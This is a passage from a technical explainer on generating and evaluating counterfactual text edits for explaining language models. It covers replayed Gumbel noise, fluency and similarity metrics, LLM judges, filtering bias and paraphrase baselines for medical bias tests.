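Ravfogel and colleagues found that the edit often failed on sentences that did mention the Louvre. Of 75 sentences that had placed the museum in Paris, 54.6% placed it in Rome after the edit and the rest still placed it in Paris. Other details changed too. A sentence saying the museum was founded in Paris in 1308 became one saying a pope founded it in Rome in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues count this as a failure to make a minimal change, caused either by the edit itself or by the model's associations with Rome. The second cause seems less like a fault, since a Louvre in Rome would need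 a different founder.

### Many mechanisms fit the same probabilities

The Gumbel-max formula is an assumption about how randomness selects words. Other rules produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. A common one, inverse transform sampling, lays the words' probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that range, and picks the word whose segment contains it. The counterfactual then depends on the order in which the program happens to list the words.

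In the three-word example, suppose all we know is that the original word was *wonderful*. Calculating what would have followed *and* under three rules gives:

| Rule | wonderful | good | dreadful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gumbel-max | 58% | 33% | 9% |
| One number, order *wonderful, good, dreadful* | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| One number, order *wonderful, dreadful, good* | 58% | 21% | 21% |

No experiment on the model's outputs could show which row is right, because all three rules assign the same probabilities to the words before the change and to the words after it. Ravfogel and colleagues argue for the first rule because it doesn't depend on an arbitrary order and has long been used in research on human choice. They also prove that if the mechanism adds independent noise from the same distribution to each logit and picks the highest total, the noise must be Gumbel noise. This proof rules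 out alternatives only if one accepts that the mechanism has this form. Other rules are also counterfactually stable, and Chatzi and colleagues cite work by Haugh and Singal arguing that stability itself must be justified in each application.

This limits what a replayed text can explain. A claim such as "this answer would have been *good*" depends on the chosen rule, but an average over many noise draws doesn't, because the mean output before the change is the same under every rule, and so is the mean output after it. Ordinary resampling is therefore enough to estimate an average treatment effect, and replay only makes the estimate less noisy.

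### Noise attached to words and noise attached to meanings

Another objection is that replaying token-level noise takes no account of what the tokens mean. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2025) gives the example of a text adventure in which a player meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. If the bear is replaced with a lion, replaying the noise makes option 2 more likely, because that was the observed token. But option 2 is now to face the lion, so choosing the same number reverses the player's cautious behaviour.

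Their method introduces a variable *Y* for the meaning of an action, such as cautious or courageous, and proceeds in three steps:

1. Infer the noise behind the observed meaning, here "cautious", and ignore the token.
2. Use that noise to calculate how likely each meaning would be in the new situation.
3. Sample ordinary actions in the new situation and reweight them to match those probabilities.

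For the last step, the weight of an action *a* under a meaning *y* is

P(a | y) = P(y | a) · P(a) / P(y)

where all the probabilities refer to the new situation. The method needs only samples from the language model, so it also works with commercial chatbots, but it needs many of them.

Pona and colleagues compared their method with token-level replay on short biographies. They altered GPT2-XL internally to write about women instead of men and defined *Y* as the person's profession. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with token-level replay and in 4% with their method. In a second test, they changed the last token of prompts taken from Reddit comments and defined *Y* as the emotion expressed. The emotion changed in 32% of cases with token-level replay and in 2% with their method.

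The large gaps are unsurprising because the method keeps *Y* stable and the test measures whether *Y* stayed stable. With categories that a language model had identified itself, the gap was smaller, at 54% and 27% on the Reddit comments. Whether stability is desirable depends on what the researcher wants to explain. If a model gives women different professions from men, an auditor looking for bias needs to see that change, and a method that holds the profession fixed will hide it. The same choice between direct and total effects arose with job applications.

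### Replayed noise compared with a prompt for minimal edits

McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, use replay to generate improved versions of students' writing that stay close to the original. Their system infers the noise behind a student's text, changes the prompt to request a different score on a marking rubric, and generates a new text with

next word = argmax over w of [ z(w) + β · u(w) ]

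The factor β controls how strongly the old noise pulls the new text towards the original. The best values were small, 0.1 for summaries by schoolchildren and 0.05 for essays by university students learning English. With β below 1, the noise still makes the new text more similar to the original, but the result is no longer the counterfactual that the Gumbel-max formula defines. In the earlier example with *good*, multiplying the noise by 0.1 gives totals of 1.99 for *wonderful* and 1.16 for *good*, so the program would not reproduce the original word from an unchanged prompt. The prompt also encourages similarity, because it contains the student's text and a request to stay close to it.

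The system's second component is training on marked student writing, which teaches the model what each score looks like. McNichols and colleagues tested the components separately with Llama 3.1 8B. They measured similarity as 1 minus a normalised edit distance counted in characters. They measured validity as the agreement between the requested score and the score that a trained GPT-4.1-mini gave the generated text, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

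| Version | Summaries: similarity | Summaries: validity | Essays: similarity | Essays: validity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt for a minimal edit | 0.314 | 0.183 | 0.305 | 0.188 |
| The same with replayed noise | 0.560 | 0.168 | 0.402 | 0.148 |
| Trained model without replay | 0.324 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.608 |
| Gumbel Machine (both) | 0.391 | 0.668 | 0.477 | 0.404 |

Gumbel Machine beats the minimal-edit prompt on every measure, but the gain in validity comes entirely from the training. Replay raises similarity but lowers validity, slightly on the summaries and by a third on the essays. These two aims usually conflict, and β is a convenient way to choose a balance between them.

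A larger model reduces the need for either component. Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted to identify the words behind the original score and replace them, reached a similarity of 0.477 and a validity of 0.405 on the essays, practically the same as Gumbel Machine. On the summaries, its similarity was higher than Gumbel Machine's (0.554) but its validity was lower (0.434).

McNichols and colleagues describe the results as counterfactuals under a stand-in model of the writer, since students don't write by adding Gumbel noise to Llama's logits. How well the stand-in fits matters, because an untrained model assigns very low probability to students' mistakes, so only extreme noise can explain them.

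Four teachers each compared Gumbel Machine's rewrites of 50 summaries with rewrites from the minimal-edit prompt, giving 200 judgements. They found Gumbel Machine's rewrite closer to the student's text in 64 cases, the minimal-edit rewrite closer in 39, and no difference in 97. They rated the two about equally useful for teaching.

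## Checking that an edit is fluent and changes only what it should

The teachers who compared rewrites of students' summaries had the original beside them and could see what had changed. Most studies rely on automatic scores, many of which come from research on translation and paraphrase, where the new text should mean the same as the old one. A counterfactual should change one part of the meaning and keep the rest. A very high similarity score is therefore a good sign for a paraphrase but may show that a counterfactual has failed. For instance, the generator may have only replaced *wonderful* with *marvellous*.

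Take three attempts to reverse the verdict on the acting in *The plot is thin but the acting is truly wonderful*:

| Edit | Text | Word edits ÷ 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | The plot is thin and the acting is truly dreadful. | 0.2 |
| Off-target | The plot is rich but the acting is truly dreadful. | 0.2 |
| Broken | The plot is thin but the acting is dreadful wonderful. | 0.1 |

The off-target edit also reverses the verdict on the plot. If a classifier responds to both plot and acting, the better plot will hide part of the effect of the worse acting. The broken edit is ungrammatical and contradicts itself, but edit distance ranks it first and gives the other two edits the same score.

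### Perplexity and masked-word loss

For a text of *n* tokens, perplexity, usually calculated with GPT-2, is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 40 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from 40 equally likely ones. Grammatical mistakes raise perplexity because they are improbable. Suppose *wonderful* is a thousand times less probable after *dreadful* than after *truly*. If the other tokens' probabilities stay the same, changing *truly wonderful* to *dreadful wonderful* multiplies the perplexity of a ten-token sentence by 1000^(1/10), or about 2. In a 230-token film review, the same mistake raises perplexity by only 3%. For long texts, it therefore makes more sense to score only the changed words and their neighbours.

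Perplexity doesn't depend on the original text, so it can't detect an off-target change. *Rich but dreadful* is a natural contrast, and GPT-2 may well give it a lower perplexity than the good edit.

A lower perplexity isn't always better, either. Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, had six language models reverse the sentiment of film reviews and compared the results with edits by people. These are five of the eight sources:

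| Source of the edit | Perplexity | Normalised edit distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 51.1 | 0.16 |
| Crowd workers | 48.0 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 49.1 | 0.29 |
| Mistral 56B | 35.6 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 70B | 33.9 | 1.37 |

The two models with the lowest perplexity changed far more of the review than people did, and Llama 2 made more edits than the original had words. Another language model's prose is probably easier for GPT-2 to predict than a film fan's. A better target is therefore the perplexity of the original text, or a ratio of 1 between the edited and original perplexities. Perplexity also depends on the kind of text. Crowd workers' edits had a perplexity of 48 on film reviews and 229 on a hate-speech dataset full of slang and unusual spellings.

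The masked-word loss for a word is −ln of the probability that a masked language model gives to that word when only that word is hidden. Dividing the edited text's average loss by the original's gives a ratio like the one Ross and colleagues reported for MiCE. Because the model uses the words on both sides, the loss can be high for *but* in *thin but dreadful* as well as for *dreadful*. A single mistake in a long text still has little effect on the average, and the off-target edit would still pass. Repetitive text also scores well, since the model can copy the hidden word from the repetition.

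### Fluency scores compared with readers

Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025), in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, tested such scores against human judgement. Their classifier labels sentences from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee as hawkish (favouring tighter policy), dovish (looser policy) or neutral. They compared Polyjuice with PPLM, which steers GPT-2 towards the target label as it generates text, and RELITC, which masks the words that matter most to the classifier and refills them one by one.

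Native English speakers rated the fluency of 300 edited sentences from 1 to 5, with five ratings per sentence. Central bank employees rated the edits of only five original sentences, for both fluency and plausibility. An edit is plausible if it resembles real sentences with the target label and its changes suit the subject.

| Generator | Perplexity | Edit distance | Fluency, general readers | Fluency, experts | Plausibility, experts |
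| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPLM | 37.0 | 0.69 | 2.86 | 2.26 | 1.83 |
| Polyjuice | 91.0 | 0.31 | 3.40 | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| RELITC | 100.9 | 0.14 | 3.43 | 3.90 | 2.12 |

PPLM has by far the best perplexity and the worst fluency ratings. It writes up to a fixed length and often stops mid-sentence, as in one questionnaire text that ends with "during his first 100". Every word of an unfinished sentence can be easy to predict, so a missing ending doesn't necessarily raise perplexity. PPLM also had the best perplexity when Dobiczek and colleagues scored the texts with a model from a different family, so its result isn't explained only by GPT-2 having both written and scored its texts.

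Across all the texts, perplexity had a correlation of only −0.06 with general readers' fluency ratings. Edit distance had a slightly stronger correlation, at −0.21, presumably because a lightly edited sentence is still mostly as a central banker wrote it.

On the five originals that both groups rated, experts and general readers differed by at most 0.22 points on average, so judging fluency doesn't seem to require specialists, but judging whether a text makes sense does. RELITC changed a statement that the "expansion in economic activity" was still robust into one that "the impact of the response" was still robust. The new sentence is fluent, but the experts could not tell what it meant. No generator reached an average plausibility of 3.

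### Embedding similarity and entailment

Embedding similarity compares the vectors of the two texts, usually by their cosine. All three edits of the example sentence are about the plot and acting of a film, and all keep at least eight of its ten words, so their scores will be high and close together. Replacing *wonderful* with *marvellous* should score higher than any of them. No threshold can separate the good edit from the off-target one, because the score doesn't show which part of the meaning changed. A low score can still be a sign that the generator has changed the subject.

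A classifier trained on SNLI can give more specific information by judging whether each text entails the other. If the new text is a paraphrase, both entailments hold. If the generator added something, the original doesn't entail the new text, and if it left something out, the new text doesn't entail the original. For example, the original review entails *The plot is thin*, but *The plot is thin* doesn't entail the review, so the generator left something out.

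Applied to whole texts, this test fails every successful counterfactual, since the good edit contradicts the original. It becomes useful if the researcher splits the review into claims:

- The edited text should entail *the plot is thin*. The good edit does, and the off-target edit contradicts it.
- The edited text should contradict *the acting is wonderful*. The good and off-target edits both do. For the broken edit, the classifier's answer is anyone's guess.
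- The original should entail every claim in the edited text except the one about the acting. This catches additions, such as an invented director.

An entailment test compares only what two texts claim, so it misses changes in spelling, tone and length. If the generator corrects every typo in a review, as GPT-4o did, the two versions still entail each other.

### Filtering and rating by attribute

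Instead of giving meaning a single score, researchers can check each attribute separately. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, did this to test whether a classifier labels internet comments as toxic just because they mention a particular group. They asked Google's language model LaMDA to rewrite harmless comments that mention, for example, Islam so that each was "not about Muslims", and it produced up to 16 versions of each comment. A version passed the automatic filter if it scored above 0.5 on two measures of similarity and if a small classifier put the probability that it still mentioned the group below 0.5.

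Fryer and colleagues measured the similarity between the original and the edit using BLEU, which counts word overlap, and BERTScore, which pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text according to BERT's embeddings. BERTScore's recall is low if something in the original has no counterpart in the edit, and its precision is low if the edit contains something new. They used the F1 score, which combines the two, so both additions and deletions lower the result.

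They ranked the versions that passed by average similarity and sent the top one to human raters, who answered four questions:

1. Is the text fluent and consistent?
2. Does it mention the group explicitly, implicitly or not at all?
3. Should it have the same toxicity label as the original?
4. How similar is its meaning to the original's, from 0 to 4?

A score of 4 means that the edit changed only what was necessary. A 3 allows a neutral or similar substitute, such as another religion, and a 2 allows a small further change. An edit counted as good if it was fluent, did not mention the group, kept the label and scored at least 2. In one example, LaMDA changed a comment that some people are born transgender to say that some are born left-handed. This preserves the argument better than deleting the word would.

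For comments that mention Islam, Fryer and colleagues compared LaMDA with three other methods:

| Method | Fluent | No mention left | Good overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting words on a list | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% |
| Substituting words on a list | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| Polyjuice | 71.2% | 15.4% | 10.5% |
| LaMDA | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% |

All of LaMDA's edits had passed the attribute classifier, but raters judged that 29% still mentioned Islam. For comments about transgender people, the figure was 56%. Implicit mentions are probably hard for a small classifier to detect. The instructions to raters give the example of a "bathroom bill", a phrase most readers would connect with transgender people although it doesn't name them. Replacing *transgender athletes* with *cisgender athletes* also leaves an implicit mention, because people rarely use the phrase *cisgender athletes*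 outside discussions of transgender athletes.

The ranking also caused failures. Of 200 comments for which raters rejected the top version, 105 had an acceptable version further down the list. Because the ranking places versions more similar to the original higher, it tends to put edits that change too little near the top. Versions should therefore be ranked by similarity only after a reliable check that the target attribute has changed.

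### Aspect-level checks

*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen, 2026) also checks the attributes that should not change. It edits product reviews that give opinions on several aspects, such as a laptop's battery and screen. The system, CAVE-ABSA, finds the phrase that expresses an opinion on the target aspect, rewrites only that phrase, and repairs the grammar. A classifier that predicts the sentiment towards each aspect must then confirm that the sentiment towards the target has flipped and that the rest is unchanged.

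Candidates must also pass checks on fluency, similarity, edit size and contradictions. The contradiction check rejects conflicting judgements of one aspect, as in "The trackpad is poor and smooth", and would also reject *dreadful wonderful*. Another score compares graphs of the original and edited sentences' meaning, leaving out the edited phrase. It is the number of relations the graphs share divided by the number that appear in either. If the original has eight such relations and the edit keeps seven and adds one, the score is 7/9 ≈ 0.78.

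The table shows what happened when Rafiuddin and colleagues changed individual checks. Every column except the last covers only the candidates that survived filtering.

| Version | Target flipped | Other aspects kept | Fluency (0–100) | Contradictions | Candidates surviving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All checks | 92.4% | 91.1% | 91.8 | 4.6% | 68.9% |
| No check on other aspects | 94.1% | 69.6% | 90.5 | 8.4% | 72.8% |
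| No contradiction check | 92.7% | 90.4% | 91.2 | 13.8% | 74.5% |
| Sentiment of whole sentence only | 89.3% | 74.8% | 88.9 | 10.6% | 65.1% |
| Prompted rewriting (separate baseline) | 84.8% | 64.2% | 91.3 | 14.6% | 52.7% |

Prompted rewriting is as fluent as the full system, but more than a third of its surviving edits change another aspect. Removing the check on other aspects slightly raises the share of flipped targets but leaves three times as many off-target changes, so a researcher who measured only flip rate and fluency would prefer the version without the check. With all the checks in place, about 69 of every 100 candidates pass, and about six of those 69 still change another aspect.

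The checks also miss some faults. One printed example changes "The battery lasts all day, but the screen is dull" to "The battery drains quickly, but the screen is dull". Rafiuddin and colleagues call this edit valid, even though both clauses are now complaints and "but" no longer marks a contrast.

The quality of the aspect classifier limits these checks. When the same researchers used the surviving edits to test four aspect classifiers, the best one changed its prediction for only 72.1% of the edited aspects. They interpret this as a weakness of the classifiers. If the checking classifier is no better, it will reject many correct edits. A researcher should never use the explained model to check whether the target attribute changed, because this would remove every edit that didn't change the model's prediction and make the model look more responsive than it is.

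### Language models as judges

Prompting a large language model to judge edits is easier than training a classifier for every attribute. Nguyen and colleagues tested how reliable these judgments are by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 human-written counterfactuals, some with the correct label and some with a wrong one. Each model rated from 1 to 4 how well the text matched the label, and the researchers counted a 3 or 4 as agreement.

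| Judge and task | Agrees with correct label | Agrees with wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, film reviews | 96.4% | 22.6% |
| GPT-3.5, edited premises | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| GPT-3.5, edited hypotheses | 98.6% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4, film reviews | 92.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4, edited premises | 87.7% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4, edited hypotheses | 95.5% | 42.1% |

On sentence pairs, GPT-3.5 agreed with almost any label, so its agreement was little evidence that the label was right. Nguyen and colleagues then asked the judges to choose one of the three labels instead. GPT-3.5 chose correctly for 54.9% of premises and 63.1% of hypotheses, against 33% for guessing. GPT-4 chose correctly for 59.3% and 75.8%, though for GPT-4 it's less clear that choosing a label works better than asking for agreement. Current models are much stronger, but the test is easy to repeat with any of them by mixing some deliberately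 mislabelled texts into the batch and counting how many the judge accepts.

GPT-4 had even more trouble judging the size of an edit. It rated the film-review edits for unnecessary alterations, with 4 as the best score. Crowd workers, who had changed about 14% of a review, got 2.95, while Llama 2 70B got 3.05 despite an edit distance of 1.37. A few lines of code can calculate edit distance exactly, so there is no reason to leave this part to a judge.

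When asked to change a premise so that it entailed "The photographer is taking a photo of a dog", GPT-4 simply copied that sentence into the premise. The result is fluent and has the correct label, but it keeps nothing of the original scene. GPT-4 still gave its own edit perfect marks.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 strongly prefers its own edits. It clearly did for hateful posts, giving its own edits an average score of 3.67 and people's edits 3.26, but on film reviews it rated the edits of two other models slightly higher than its own. The researchers also read 14 reviews for which GPT-4 had scored its own edit above an expert's on every criterion, and they disagreed with it on 12. GPT-4's versions often changed or left out violent or sexual content. The researchers suspect that safety training made GPT-4 prefer the harmless version, although nobody had asked it to judge harm.

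### How the choice of judge changes the flip rate

*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 judge models with 90 people. They judged whether edits made by five generators using FIZLE and FLARE changed the label a reader would give, rather than the prediction of a model being explained. This table covers edits that Qwen2.5 7B wrote with FIZLE. The paper reports judges' rates as differences from the human rate, but the printed signs would put some judges above 100%, so the rates here assume the opposite sign.

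| Who labels the edits | News topics | Film reviews | SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 80% | 62% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, the generator itself | 60% | 86% | 56% |
| Phi-4 | 61% | 86% | 65% |
| Mistral Large | 31% | 84% | 62% |
| BERT trained on the task | 35% | 85% | 66% |

On news, the flip rate nearly doubles when Phi-4 replaces Mistral Large. The judges also undercount flips on news and overcount them on film reviews, so no single correction factor would fix both errors.

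Judges that came from a different model family than the generator and weren't trained on the dataset were closest to people's judgments 2.17 times as often as they were furthest from them. For judges trained on the dataset, the ratio was only 0.54, although they were generally the most accurate on ordinary texts. Mistral Large is in the first group but still did worst on news in this table, so an independent judge won't always match people well. Wang and colleagues found that even the best judge differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points.

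Some of that gap may come from the human figures. People labelled only 45 edits for each generator and dataset, so a rate of 80% has a standard error of 6 points. The annotators agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance, divided by the largest possible agreement beyond chance. With three equally common labels, 0.55 means that two people choose the same label about 70% of the time. Yet the human flip rate on SNLI was 100% for all five generators with both methods, a total of 450 edits, which is surprising for sentence pairs on which people often disagree. If the true rate is lower, the judges are more accurate than the gap suggests.

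### Human ratings

Human ratings of fluency depend on how the question is worded. Dobiczek and colleagues note that many studies ask whether a text "reads like good English" without defining this further. Their own definition covers grammar, spelling, usual terms and names, capital letters and unfinished sentences. It is stricter, but it combines faults that may affect the explained model differently. For example, missing capitals lower the rating even if the classifier ignores case.

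People also overlook small changes in long texts, so raters should see the two versions side by side with the differences marked. Raters should not know which method wrote an edit or how the model being explained responded to it. Fryer and colleagues hid the method from their raters, held two practice rounds to settle unclear cases, and had a third person decide when two disagreed. But the raters were three of the paper's authors, all white citizens of Western countries, which they say may have affected what they considered a neutral substitute.

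### Feeding an editor its own output

None of these measures shows whether a smaller edit was possible. In *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*, Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023) note that no minimality score can be called optimal unless the best edit is known, which it rarely is. As a partial substitute, they run an editor on its own output.

Suppose an editor turns a positive review into a negative one by changing two words. The researcher then asks it to make the negative version positive. Restoring the original would take two changes, and we already know that the classifier labels the original positive. If the editor makes five changes, it has missed a solution that certainly exists, by a margin of three. Filandrianos and colleagues call their measure of such failures inconsistency. It needs no human reference texts, and repeating the process many times can reveal habits of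 the editor that a single edit hides. (Reber and colleagues also rewrite a rewrite, but to cancel accidental changes rather than to detect them.)

An editor can be consistent and still make bad edits. If it replaces all ten words of a sentence on every pass, every edit is the same size and the inconsistency is zero. Comparing edit sizes also doesn't measure fluency or off-target changes. Reading the text after several passes may help with those, because small changes accumulate. For example, a generator that drops a minor detail from a review on each pass will eventually leave only the verdict.

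### When only the easy texts survive

Every filter discards some edits, and those that remain may not be typical. Deleting words gave a good counterfactual for a third of the comments about Islam. For those comments, substitution also worked in 98.5% of cases and LaMDA in 75%. Fryer and colleagues call these comments "easy". In "The Muslim woman…", for example, "Muslim" is an adjective that can be removed. Deletion fails for a comment complaining that an article never mentioned "islam", "islamic" or "Muslim", because it leaves three empty pairs of quotation marks.

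The explained model may respond differently to easy and hard texts. Suppose a dataset has 100 easy comments, where removing the mention lowers the toxicity score by 0.05, and 100 hard ones, where it lowers the score by 0.30. The true average effect is −0.175. If the filter keeps 90 of the easy comments and 30 of the hard ones, the estimate is

(90 × −0.05 + 30 × −0.30) / 120 ≈ −0.11

Giving the two groups equal weight again would correct this estimate, but only if the 30 hard comments that survived are typical of the 70 that did not. Adding more comments would not correct it.

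In the main result of Fryer and colleagues, the toxicity score fell by an average of 0.08 with substitution, 0.15 with LaMDA and 0.17 with deletion, counting only edits that raters accepted. They suggest that substitution has smaller effects because it replaces one religion with another, and the toxicity classifier may treat all religions as similarly toxic. That is plausible, but each average covers a different set of comments, those that the method edited successfully, so the gaps between methods may partly reflect which comments were included. Comparing the methods only on comments that all of them edited successfully would fix this, although the result would then apply only to easy comments.

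Rafiuddin and colleagues leave a related gap by reporting that 68.9% of candidates survive, but not how many reviews lose all their candidates. An average over reviews would be biased if nearly a third of the reviews keep no candidates, but not if every review keeps about two thirds of them, and the reported rate fits either case.

Filters also distort fluency comparisons. In their survey, Wang and colleagues warn that methods that use GPT-2 to discard awkward sentences often beat unfiltered methods on fluency scores. If GPT-2 also calculates the score, the comparison is circular in the same way that Pham and colleagues found when BERT supplied the words for both the method and its test. A fair comparison gives every generator the same filter and the same number of attempts.

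### Can a model still tell edited text from natural text?

Checking listed attributes can't reveal a side effect that nobody listed. One way to look for such side effects is to train a detector to distinguish edited texts from natural ones. The natural texts must have the same value of the target attribute as the edited ones. For example, if the edits criticise the acting, the natural texts must be real reviews that also criticise the acting, or the detector will learn to recognise criticism instead.

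The detector's accuracy limits how much the difference can matter. If both sets are the same size and the best possible detector is right with probability *a*, the mean output of any model with outputs between 0 and 1 can differ between the sets by at most

2a − 1

At a = 0.5, the sets are indistinguishable and the limit is zero. The limit rises to 0.10 at a = 0.55 and 0.80 at a = 0.9. A detector trained on a few hundred texts may be much less accurate than the best possible one, so low accuracy is encouraging but doesn't prove that the edits are clean.

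A detector's high accuracy need not invalidate an experiment, because the detector may rely on a feature that doesn't affect the explained model, such as the style of the quotation marks. Researchers can use the detector's features to decide what to test next. For instance, Llama 2 70B's film reviews would probably be easy to detect from their low perplexity alone.

Researchers with access to the explained model's internal vectors can also use them to test edits. Dobiczek and colleagues calculated the average distance, in the classifier's last layer, between each edit and real sentences with the target label. The averages for their three generators were almost the same, between 32.2 and 33.6. Experts even tended to rate the more distant edits as more plausible, although the correlation of 0.28 came from very few texts and was not statistically significant. Average distance seems too crude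 a test. A simple classifier trained on the same vectors should be more sensitive. If it can separate edited from natural text, the explained model represents some difference between them, though that difference may not affect its output.

With a commercial chatbot, a researcher can only ask whether a text looks edited. A wrong answer is weak evidence that signs of editing don't affect the chatbot's responses, since it might respond differently to edited text even if it is bad at identifying it.

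### A checking procedure

The cheap and exact checks should come first, and the explained model's output should play no part in deciding which edits to keep.

1. Before generating anything, write down the target attribute, the attributes that must stay fixed, and the consequential changes that are allowed, such as *but* becoming *and*.
2. Compare each edit with its original by program. Record the edit distance, the change in length, and any changes to names, numbers, spelling and capital letters. Reject unfinished texts and copies of the prompt.
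3. Have a model that is neither the generator nor the explained model label the target attribute without seeing the intended label. Include some texts with known labels to measure its error rate.
4. Check the fixed attributes one at a time, and test entailment in both directions for every claim outside the target.
5. Compare the perplexity or masked-word loss around the changed words with the same passage in the original. Use large differences to select texts for inspection, and don't rank edits by the lowest score.
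6. Have at least two people read a random sample of the accepted edits and another of the rejected ones, beside the originals. They should answer separate questions about fluency, the target attribute and everything else, and specialist texts need at least one specialist. If 100 accepted edits contain no faults, the true share of faulty edits is probably below 3%. If the rejected sample contains many good edits, the filter is too strict or has a bias.
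7. Run the explained model on the accepted edits. Report how many originals have no accepted edit and how they differ from the rest, and write edits by hand for some of them to see whether the effect is the same.

A search for edits that flip the explained model's prediction has to run that model throughout, because it uses the model's output to choose each edit. Steps 2 to 6 then apply to the edits the search returns, and the researcher should report the share that fails alongside the flip rate.

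## Comparing an edit's effect with that of a paraphrase

An edit can pass all these checks and still mislead, because a language model may change its answer after almost any rewording. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues gave 919 diagnosis questions from a medical exam to an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, after removing every question in which the patient's gender was medically relevant. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the model's answers, but paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias.

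The gap of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). In a version with 70 billion parameters, swapping the gender changed 7.4% of answers and paraphrasing changed 6.0%, a statistically significant gap (p = 0.04). Gender does seem to affect the larger model's answers, but reporting only the 7.4% would greatly exaggerate the effect.

### Versions of a treatment

A researcher can change a patient's gender in a text by replacing "28M" with "28F", swapping the pronouns or choosing a different first name, and each option changes particular words as well as the gender. Epidemiologists call a treatment with several versions a compound treatment. *Causal inference with multiple versions of treatment and application to personalized medicine* (2020) gives the example of cancer patients assigned to "targeted therapy". They receive different drugs, so the measured effect depends on which drugs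 they got. It makes sense to speak of a single effect only if every version has the same effect, an assumption called treatment variation irrelevance.

*Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (Caetano, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) shows that, even with random assignment, the average effect can give some versions of a treatment a negative weight, so making one of those versions more effective would lower the average.

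In tests of language models, different versions of the same edit can have different effects. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares ways of signalling a person's race or gender, including names, explicit statements and dialect. A study using only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of bias in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

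Yang and colleagues respond by estimating how much rewording in general changes the output. Their paraphrase baseline can't separate the effect of gender from that of the words that express it, but it shows whether changing those words affects the output more than the same amount of neutral rewording.

### A paraphrase of the same size

The procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate the share of the original's tokens that the targeted edit changes.
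2. Have a language model, here GPT-5.2, paraphrase the original while changing the same share. If the result is off by more than half a percentage point, report the measured share to the model and ask again, up to 50 times.
3. Run the explained model on the original, the edited text and the paraphrase.
4. Measure how far each new output is from the original output, and test whether the edit moved it further than the paraphrase did.

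In one example, a 28-year-old woman asks about pain in her arms when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one of the message's 58 tokens, so the paraphrase also changes one, turning a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache".

Yang and colleagues tested whether the size of the paraphrase matters by changing between 5% and 60% of the tokens in 100 patient descriptions. As the share increased, the flip rate on whether the patient could manage at home rose from 6% to 14%. A paraphrase that changes much more of the text than the edit does could therefore hide a real effect, while one that changes much less could suggest an effect that isn't there. Their simpler second baseline adds an irrelevant sentence, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment", to the start of the text. It has the same weakness because the added sentence has a fixed length.

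### Shifts that the flip rate misses

Suppose an edit lowers a model's probability of answering "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. The answer is still "yes", so the flip rate records no change. Yang and colleagues therefore prefer measures that compare the probabilities directly, mainly the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D_KL(P ‖ M) + ½ D_KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2

*P* and *Q* are the output distributions before and after the edit, *M* is their average, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With logarithms to base 2, JSD runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Here *M* is 0.90 for "yes" and 0.10 for "no", so

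D_KL(P ‖ M) = 0.95 log₂(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.024

D_KL(Q ‖ M) = 0.85 log₂(0.85/0.90) + 0.15 log₂(0.15/0.10) ≈ 0.018

and JSD ≈ 0.021. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 would change the answer, but its JSD is only about 0.0003. The flip rate counts this tiny shift and misses the first one, which is about 70 times larger by JSD.

For each text *i*, the test uses the difference

Δᵢ = JSD(original, edit) − JSD(original, paraphrase)

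and asks whether its mean is above zero. In simulations with effects of known size, JSD reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate nearly always missed.

### MedPerturb with a paraphrase baseline

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares how language models and people respond to changes in patient descriptions that should not affect care. Llama 3 8B swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the language more uncertain ("maybe", "sort of") or more colourful ("wow", "really"). Four models and 36 medical students then judged whether each patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, or needed a test or other resource. The researchers concluded that gender and style influence the models more than they influence people.

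Yang and colleagues repeated this part of the study with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on 100 descriptions. They compared four kinds of edit with the paraphrase baseline across three questions, five measures and both models, which made 120 comparisons. Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing, all for colourful language and the smaller model. Colourful language flipped that model's answers about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. Neither gender edit differed significantly from paraphrasing on any question.

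These results undermine the claim that the models respond to gender in particular. They don't show whether models are less stable than people, because nobody gave the medical students paraphrases. If the students gave the same answers despite rewordings that changed the models' answers, the models would still be less stable than the students, but the explanation would be sensitivity to wording in general.

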